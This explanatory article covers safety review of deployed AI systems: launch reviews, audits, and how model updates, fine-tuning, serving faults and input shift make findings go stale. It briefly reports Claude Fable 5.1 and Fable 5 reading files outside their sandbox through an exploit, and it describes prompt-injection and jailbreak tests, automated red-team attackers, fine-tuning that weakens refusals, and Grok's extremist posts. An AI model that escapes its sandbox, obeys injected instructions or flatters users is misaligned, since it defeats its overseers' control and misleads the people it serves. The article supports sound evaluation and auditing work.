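# Safety Review of Deployed AI Systems: Launch Review, Recurring Review and Post-Incident Analysis

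## What is a launch review, and what can it establish?

Safety review of an AI system means finding out what harm the system could do and whether its safeguards hold. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, do their fullest safety review just before release. They base the decision to release on this assessment, called a launch review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) report the results of such reviews.

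After release, an AI system runs for months or years. Its developer updates it, its customers reconfigure it, and people make requests that nobody tested before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-release evaluation as valuable but limited by its controlled settings. The practical question is how long the results of such an evaluation remain valid and what should prompt another one.

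### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. The system is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools, memory and interface. People use the system, rather than the model by itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that modern systems rarely consist of one model working alone.

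Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good illustration because the two products have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has filters that block hazardous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can call it directly. When a filter on Fable 5.1 flags a request, most of its interfaces send the request to another model (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5 for biology), so one conversation can involve more than one model.

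The parts around the network can greatly change a safety result. Anthropic rated Fable 5.1's behaviour as appropriate throughout in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm (±14 points) when testers used the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, which uses a system prompt, the figure was 94% (±7). A business that builds its own product on the bare model can't cite the 94% as a result for that product, because it was measured on a different system.

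### Kinds of review

A recurring review is a safety assessment that someone repeats after release. It takes three forms:

- A scheduled review comes at fixed intervals. A bank might retest its chat assistant every January.
- A triggered review follows a defined event. A hospital might rerun its tests because the supplier has updated the model.
- Continuous monitoring is ongoing measurement of the running system, with thresholds that raise an alarm. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra inside the company, where a monitor for misbehaviour by the model pages staff who can stop the work.

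In an audit, people who did not build the system, whether inside or outside the company, check safety claims against evidence. For example, a regulator audits a developer when it reads the developer's test logs to see whether they support a published refusal rate. Audits can happen before or after launch.

Post-incident analysis is the investigation of a specific failure, its causes and the safeguards that should have caught it. An airline does this when it works out why its assistant offered a passenger a discount that doesn't exist. The analysis may lead to a look-back review, a search of past records for similar events that went unnoticed. One of Anthropic's outside testers did something similar on a small scale after catching Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox (the sealed test environment). The tester found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

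### How a launch review proceeds

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, first needs to know the worst that someone could do with its model. Capability tests address this, often with the model's safeguards removed. Anthropic gave its biology and chemistry experts an early version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, since refusals would have made the model look weaker than it is. The experts developed catastrophic weapons scenarios with its help and scored how much it added, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

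The company then compared this evidence with thresholds in its own policy. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to replace the scarce specialists needed to make a novel one. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. The CB-2 judgement was based on more than a single score, and took into account that the model rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. For a separate threshold, on automating AI research, Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily experience with the model, because it had dropped automated tests on which recent models had exceeded the best human scores. A launch finding therefore depends partly on expert judgement, and a reader can't recompute it from the published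 numbers.

To test safeguards, testers turn the protections back on and attack them. In one test, Anthropic used another language model as the attacker. It could call the protected system up to 400 times, was told whenever a filter blocked it, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Testers also look for answers that are simply bad, and their findings can lead to changes in the product before release. For example, policy experts noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a source of relief, so Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai instructions, which partly fixed the problem.

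Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside organisations also tested the model. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to extract working exploits for known software flaws, and got none from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did get an exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had ten business days of access, along with benchmark scores and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work is useful outside evidence but falls short of an audit of the company's conclusion.

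Anthropic decided to release the model with specific protections. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but still applied the expanded biology restrictions it had chosen for the previous Mythos model. It also placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but added filters because the model's performance was approaching the upper tier.

The system card is the public record of the review, and developers usually publish it with the model. OpenAI described the card for its earlier GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate their risks before deployment. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, and a week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on the model.

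### A finding is a conditional claim

A favourable finding establishes roughly that a particular system, under particular conditions and on a particular date, stayed below a particular threshold. Reynolds (2026) makes this more exact in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, listing five things that must match before a test result can be joined to a claim about use: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where one doesn't match, the claim needs separate evidence to cover the difference. For example, the "model" a developer tests may be a different object from the "model" a customer uses, despite the shared name. Reynolds gives the case of legal-research vendors who advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them. An independent evaluation then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

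One test by Anthropic shows how much a short result leaves unsaid. It concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page in the hope that an AI agent reading the page will obey them. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. Written out in Reynolds's five fields, the finding looks like this:

| Field | In the browser test | What can change later |
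|---|---|---|
| Object | Fable 5.1 inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser, with "auto mode" safeguards on | Weights, instructions, filters, tools, memory, interface |
| Population | 110 curated browser environments, ten attempts in each | Who uses the system, what they ask of it, what the pages contain |
| Conditions | Attacks that testers first developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7; high reasoning effort | Attack methods, default settings, the access that the system has |
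| Outcome | A program checked whether the injection had succeeded | What counts as a failure, and how many failures are acceptable |
| Period | Before release on 1 September 2026 | The date, and what people have learned since |

A serving change is a change in how the same model runs, such as new filters, defaults or infrastructure. A model replacement is a switch to a different model, sometimes under the same identifier (the name customers use to call a model). An input shift is a difference between what testers sent to the system and what users and other sources send to it. A finding's period of validity is how long it remains true of the running system.

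A launch review's findings depend on the test conditions, so two correct findings about the same product can differ widely. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran two automated attackers against Fable 5.1 on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reported that, with probes for prompt injection switched on, the older attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and the newer one, which had longer and more varied training, succeeded in 12.80%.

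The date of a risk assessment matters even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, recorded the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. By 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment across its models as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

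The threshold can move as well. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed its novel-weapons threshold from significantly helping threat actors in general to replacing world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross. If he's right, a finding that a model is "below the threshold" means something different after the revision than it did before.

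### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a system passes every test. Let *p* be its true chance of failing on any one use. If the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a spotless record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

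The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that result is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures a day, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests with no failures.

In the browser test, for example, none of the 1,100 attempts (ten at each of 110 scenarios) succeeded, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.27%. That bound is too low, because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. With the safeguards off, Anthropic counted 29 successful attempts, all in 10 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. Treating each scenario as a single test gives 3/110, or about 2.7%, which is ten times higher.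 A defensible bound lies between the two.

The bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use, when they may be harder or easier. Every environment in the browser test contained an attack, unlike ordinary web pages, so the bound applies per attack and the failure rate per page visit should be much lower. But the testers developed the attacks against an older model, and a real attacker can adapt to the current one. OpenAI built its main safety tests for Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also ran those tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores describe the model more than the system. A clean record on deliberately hard tests is stronger evidence than 3/*n* suggests, provided the tests cover the right kinds of difficulty. The bound gives no information about kinds of use that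 no tester thought of. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### One assistant, from January to December

A hypothetical kitchen-appliance retailer reviews a customer-service assistant in January. The assistant calls an outside developer's model by its identifier. The retailer has given it two pages of instructions and a copy of the returns policy, lets it look up orders but not change them, and filters out abusive messages before they reach it. Staff run 3,000 simulated conversations, all in English. In these conversations, the assistant never reveals another customer's details or promises a refund that the policy excludes, and the retailer launches it.

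By December nobody has rerun the conversations, and any of the following may have changed:

- The identifier points to a newer model.
- The developer has adjusted its own filters and the default amount of reasoning before each answer.
- Staff have edited the instructions a dozen times and replaced the returns policy twice.
- The assistant can now issue refunds up to a limit, and it remembers earlier conversations.
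- It answers email as well as web chat, including attachments from strangers.
- The retailer has started selling in Germany and Poland, and customers write in German and Polish.
- Christmas shoppers ask about gifts and late deliveries, and a forum has been trading wordings that seem to produce refunds.
- After a complaint, managers have decided that a misleading answer about a warranty also counts as a failure, which no one checked for in January.

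## How does an update undo an earlier review?

An update undoes a review's finding only if that finding depended on the part that changed. If a developer puts a stricter filter in front of a model, a capability test run with the filters off is as informative as before, but a refusal rate measured through the old filter is out of date. New weights put both results in doubt. The appliance retailer would need to know what had changed since January before deciding which of its 3,000 conversations to rerun. Some changes are much easier to notice than others.

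| Change | What it breaks in the earlier finding | Whether a customer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning by the developer | Potentially any result measured on the old weights | Only if the developer announces it or changes the identifier |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The developer's results on refusals and bias, which describe the original weights | The customer knows, but the people who use its product may not |
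| Replacement or redirection of an identifier | The whole finding, because a different model now answers | On a web page about retirements or changes, usually not in the reply |
| New system instructions | Results on behaviour, such as tone and refusals | Operators see their own edits, and see the developer's only if it publishes them |
| New filters | Counts of blocked attacks and of harmless requests blocked by mistake | Indirectly, when familiar requests start or stop failing |
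| New defaults | The test conditions, such as the amount of reasoning before an answer | In the documentation, if the developer updates it |
| New routing or infrastructure | The assumption that live requests run the way the test requests did | Rarely, except through odd answers |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Developers retrain models after release to fix faults or add abilities, but retraining can have effects well beyond the intended ones. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made GPT-4o flatter its users. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early measurement of such side effects. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots, or dated versions, of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions.

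One set held 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers also put each question inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 96%. A customer who relied on the March results in June would have underestimated GPT-4's safeguards and, for questions without the jailbreak, overestimated GPT-3.5's.

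Other results in the paper drew more attention. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) and had not shown a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt).

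Narayanan and Kapoor had a good case on the prime numbers. The version of Chen and colleagues' paper they read had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", the June one almost always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for factors. The current version of the paper also includes 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still drops between March and June. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random. Many of those were even or ended in 5, and the March model could spot them easily.

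The figures from Chen and colleagues also partly support the behaviour reading. Without an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% on the primes test in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the larger drop seen with the instruction came from the June model not following it. The code score fell because the June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June model solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% in March.

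Both sides agree that behaviour changed, and refusing a request is a behaviour, so a finding that a model declines 95% of dangerous requests can stop being true even if the model has learned nothing new. Light retraining should be less likely to overturn a finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability, although Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fine-tuning can bring out abilities as well as suppress them.

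An update can change more of a model's answers than the change in its average score suggests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the June version's answers differed from the earlier version's. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Customers had little information about these changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but he objected to building on a platform that "changes in completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Customers could postpone the change by requesting the March snapshot by its date, but OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months.

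### Fine-tuning and lost safeguards

Customers can also change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's past answers to patients. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and others publish their weights so that anyone can do it. The launch review covered the model before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even harmless, commonly used datasets did some damage, though less than deliberately harmful ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews later work and reports that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm, and that training a model to reason at length can increase the risks further. Screening training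 files for harmful examples doesn't solve the problem, because a file of innocuous examples will pass and may still weaken the refusals.

*SafeGene* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning weakens safeguards on average. After researchers fine-tuned models from five families on four ordinary tasks, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. Adding a small set of extra weights designed to restore the safeguards lowered it to 28.44% and barely changed accuracy on the tasks. Customisation therefore need not leave a model less safe, but someone has to look for the damage and repair it.

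An average rise of eight points can hide a much larger rise in one model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them, while UltraMedical, a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine, did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same Llama model reached only 4.8%, so medical training alone can't fully explain the increase. The researchers suggest that the training objective matters as well as the data.

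In another benchmark, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs. The two benchmarks used different prompts and possibly different sizes of UltraMedical, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they show that a hospital can't infer the safety of its own fine-tuned model from one published score.

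Training can also have side effects unrelated to its purpose. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on a coding dataset improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias. Training on medical exam questions lowered its score on a test of truthfulness. In another setting, fine-tuning improved an unrelated behaviour, so even the direction of a side effect is hard to predict. A company that fine-tunes a model for coding and then retests only its coding would miss such side effects.

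*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 modified versions of just four small open models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A launch review of the four originals does not cover any of those versions.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

In August 2025, users of Claude models complained that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that ran the models.

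From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share was 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% for requests made through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% for those made through Google's.

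On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers caused models to produce out-of-place words, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, surfaced on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). A workaround for a related problem had hidden this bug since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the model then sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated factors, such as what the chip had computed just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

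Anthropic reports a loss of quality but no loss of safeguards. The episode is still relevant to safety review because the company's usual checks, which include safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, didn't catch the faults. Anthropic says that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. When 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, a sample of 1,000 live requests would have included about eight of them, and a test on a correctly configured server would have included none. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had found the root causes. It later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

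Faulty instructions can do more damage than faulty servers, and do it faster. On 8 July 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X published antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before had changed code upstream of the chatbot and unexpectedly restored a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the instructions rather than the language model, and said they had led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even when they were extremist.

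This is xAI's own diagnosis, and the instructions may not have been the only recent change. PolitiFact noted that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had announced improvements to Grok on 4 July. If xAI is right, even a perfect test of the model on its own would have missed the problem, because the fault was in the instructions given to the model.

xAI had already had trouble controlling who could change the chatbot. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. The company's explanation, as reported in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, was that an employee had bypassed its code review. After the July failure, xAI said it would publish the chatbot's new instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Publication allows outsiders to see edits that would otherwise be invisible to them. When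 xAI changed the instructions for Grok 4 to stop it from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, Willison was able to link to the exact lines that the company had added.

### One identifier, a year apart

These cases became known because something visibly went wrong. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a preprint from the Technical University of Munich, repeated one fairness audit over 13 months to look for change where nobody had complained.

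Facchini had language models play a venture capitalist. Each call gave the model a short startup pitch with the founder's name and university, and asked whether it would invest and how many euros. Each run kept the pitch the same and varied the founder, combining 36 names, which signalled two genders and six origins, with three elite universities (such as Harvard) and three non-elite ones (such as the University of Utah). The model assessed each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. The audit took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026. It made 248,400 calls in total, most of them in October, when six models assessed six different pitches.

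The first round included four models. By the second, Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash and Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411. Facchini had called DeepSeek-V3.1 through the hosting company Together AI, which had since withdrawn it from that service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way. The date in its identifier, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, normally means that the name will keep pointing to the same version.

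In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later the gap was €12,966. The paper expresses these gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts are spread. On this scale, the elite-education effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and the advantage for French names over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. The penalty for having attended a Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British university shrank by 79%.

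The prompts in the two rounds were byte-for-byte identical, so their wording can't explain the difference. Facchini tested nine effects together, covering education, gender, origin and the country of the university, and found that the overall pattern had changed (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about once in 200 times.

The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The fall in the elite-education effect is statistically significant if every call counts as an independent observation (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But the same 36 names recur throughout, and a stricter test that accounts for this gives a corrected p of 0.585. None of the nine effects is significant under the stricter test. The change also seems limited, since Facchini's tests rule out a shift in the elite-education effect as large as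 0.20.

When Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 audit five weeks later, the effect was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 in September. This is some reason to think that the change over the year was more than noise, but one repeat can't show how much a model normally varies between runs. The effect changed more in two other models. In Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. If GPT-4.1 also varies like this between runs, the p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence.

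The cause of the change is unknown. In the first round, Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the attribution to GPT-4.1 rests on the code that made the calls. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model. According to its documentation, it alters its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect outputs. It could also have put a different model behind the name, which the outputs alone can't rule out. Facchini claims only that the outputs returned under the identifier had changed. That is probably true, and it would be enough to make the 2025 figures a poor description of the system a customer was using in 2026.

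### A bias that outlasts the evidence for it

A customer whose model disappears will usually move to the successor. Facchini therefore also compared each of the four original models with the one that its developer was offering in September 2026:

| Developer | Original and successor | Elite-education effect (*d*) | Average gap in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
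| Google | gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411, mistral-large-2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

In each pair, the overall pattern of the nine effects differed between the original and the successor. The OpenAI comparison is the cleanest, because Facchini ran both models on the same day. The other originals date from a year earlier, so time may account for part of the difference. For the elite-education effect by itself, only DeepSeek's change remains statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. In the table, Mistral's *d* more than doubled even though the gap in euros shrank, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

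DeepSeek's bias also changed form between versions. The older model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but it gave the ones it funded €30,435 more. In the successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

In all 16 runs of the original pitch, the models favoured elite founders. Across six models and six pitches, the preference held in 33 of 36 combinations after correction, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learned from similar data, but that the evidence for it applies only to one model on one date. A newer model can therefore have the same bias even when the earlier audit is out of date. In 2026, a fund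 relying on the 2025 audit of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have correctly expected its new DeepSeek model to prefer elite founders, but would have been wrong about how strong the preference was and at which stage of the decision it appeared.

Facchini builds this into a theory called evidence anchoring. He considers whether a property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and whether the organisation accountable for the system also controls when the model changes. A company that runs open weights on its own machines has this control, so an ordinary audit can work well. A company that calls someone else's model by an identifier doesn't, and its audit can become invalid without the company knowing. One remedy is to audit a property across a developer's successive models. The other is to require developers to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify the model that produced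 each reply.

The theory's claim about expiry is better supported than its claim about persistence. Facchini chose the preference for elite education partly because it seemed to be large and present in every model, which makes its persistence a weak test. The paper also acknowledges that the theory took its current form after the first two rounds of data were in. It's unclear how many other properties persist in this way. Refusals may not, since the refusal rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 moved in opposite directions between March and June 2023. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a successor has inherited its predecessor's safeguards just because it has inherited its biases.

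### How much notice customers get

Facchini also read the public documentation and terms of the five developers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The notice these companies say they give before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

| Company | Stated notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 |
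| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still available, with no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirection | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say whether either applied. All the stated periods are far shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. They also have little contractual force, because the public terms Facchini read contain no promise of a stable model or of notice before a change, and the companies can edit their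 documentation at any time. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. One person classified all the passages, with help from a language model, so these readings have been checked less than the experimental results.

A company can also keep an identifier in use after replacing the model behind it. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, a change it disclosed in its changelog. Software that uses the old name keeps working, which is convenient for the customer, but no error message prompts anyone to repeat a review. Four of the six companies offer aliases, general names that they redirect to newer models over time. Mistral warns that people who use an alias may get changes without notice.

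Fixed model names protect against some of this. Four companies offer them, but according to Facchini only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same. Even that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic withdrew access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July with the same weights but a new safety filter, so earlier counts of blocked requests no longer applied.

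Reviewers could detect a redirection by recording which model produced each reply, if the label is accurate, but they couldn't detect a serving change this way. Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew between September and October 2026 while its replies carried the same model label, and Facchini couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed anything in between.

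## How can a review go out of date when the model has not changed?

In a launch review, testers choose the system's inputs. After launch, the inputs come from customers, attackers, web pages and other software, and the developer has very little control over them. A finding can therefore stop being true even though the weights are unchanged.

### Two kinds of shift

Statisticians write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer to it. P(*x*) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a particular answer is right for a given input. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) calls a change in P(*x*) covariate shift and a change in P(*y*|*x*) concept drift, but *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" for both.

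For a change in the mix, suppose a chat assistant fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and on 4% of long conversations with people in distress. If *s* is the share of long, distressed conversations, then

overall failure rate = (1 − *s*) × 0.1% + *s* × 4%

At launch these conversations make up 5% of use, so the overall failure rate is 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%. Then the assistant gets a reputation as a good listener, and their share rises to 30%. The failure rate becomes 0.07% + 1.2% = 1.27%, more than four times as high, although the model has not changed. At a million conversations a day, failures rise from 2,950 to 12,700 a day.

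The two separate rates are still correct, and only the 5% is out of date. A reviewer who reported both rates can recalculate the total by counting how many live conversations are long and distressed, without running new tests, but one who reported only the 0.295% has to start again. The recalculation fails if people begin sending a kind of request that nobody tested, because there is no rate for it.

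A change in the right answer is harder to deal with. Say a customer asks the appliance retailer's assistant whether a certain toaster is safe to use. In January the right answer is yes, but in March the manufacturer recalls the toaster. If the retailer then reruns its January test with the January answer key, an assistant that still says yes will pass. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this kind of change as the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from examples, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as correct. Correcting for it takes new information, such as new examples with the right answers, so someone at the retailer has to know about the recall.

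### New users, documents and tools

A general-purpose system can gain new kinds of users without anyone deciding to add them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use the same model very differently from software developers, so an average over all uses may describe neither group well. The retailer's 3,000 English conversations contain no direct evidence about its German and Polish customers.

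Existing users change their habits too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which patients may ask for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis, even if they have fewer symptoms or none. A medical chat assistant would probably get a similar rush of questions from worried users.

Many systems also look up documents before they answer, so anyone who edits those documents can change the answers. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update to a hospital's record software can redefine a variable that a model relies on. The retailer could have the same problem if a supplier sent a new price list that no longer included tax. The assistant would go on quoting prices just as fluently, but they would be too low.

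New tools mostly change how much harm a failure can do. In January, the retailer's assistant could wrongly tell a customer that a refund was on its way, and staff could correct the mistake before the retailer paid anything. By December, it can issue the refund itself. Its error rate may be the same as in January, but managers accepted that rate when the assistant could not issue refunds.

### Attacks and techniques found after release

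Launch testers can only try the attacks they know or can invent in the time available. Trajectory Labs had about 74 hours with Fable 5.1. After release, far more people can look for weaknesses, for as long as the product exists, and they can share what they find. When one of their attacks succeeds against the unchanged model, it exploits a weakness that was already there during the launch review and that the testers missed. A company that had tested only with the older of Gray Swan's two automated attackers would have reported an accurate number but trusted it far too much, since the newer attacker succeeded about six times as often.

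Overall failure rates are a poor guide to this risk. If a newly discovered wording works half the time and appears in 0.2% of requests, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. That may be a reasonable measure of the damage when a retailer is losing money on refunds, but a single success could be enough when someone wants help with a weapon, and someone with a working attack can use it whenever they like. The 3/*n* bound doesn't help either, since attackers look for requests the tests left out.

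People also find ways to improve a model's output without retraining it. They write better prompts, give it tools, have it check its own answers, or run it many times and keep the best result. A technique that works on one model may not work on the next. In Chen and colleagues' test on prime numbers, telling the model to think step by step greatly improved the March version of GPT-4's performance but made almost no difference to the June version's.

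The gain from repeated attempts is easy to estimate. Suppose a model completes some difficult task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. A reviewer who gave the model one attempt at each task would report 5%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, since a model that fails at a problem once is more likely to fail at it again. The user also has to be able to recognise a success. That's easy for a program that either runs or crashes, and much harder for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try.

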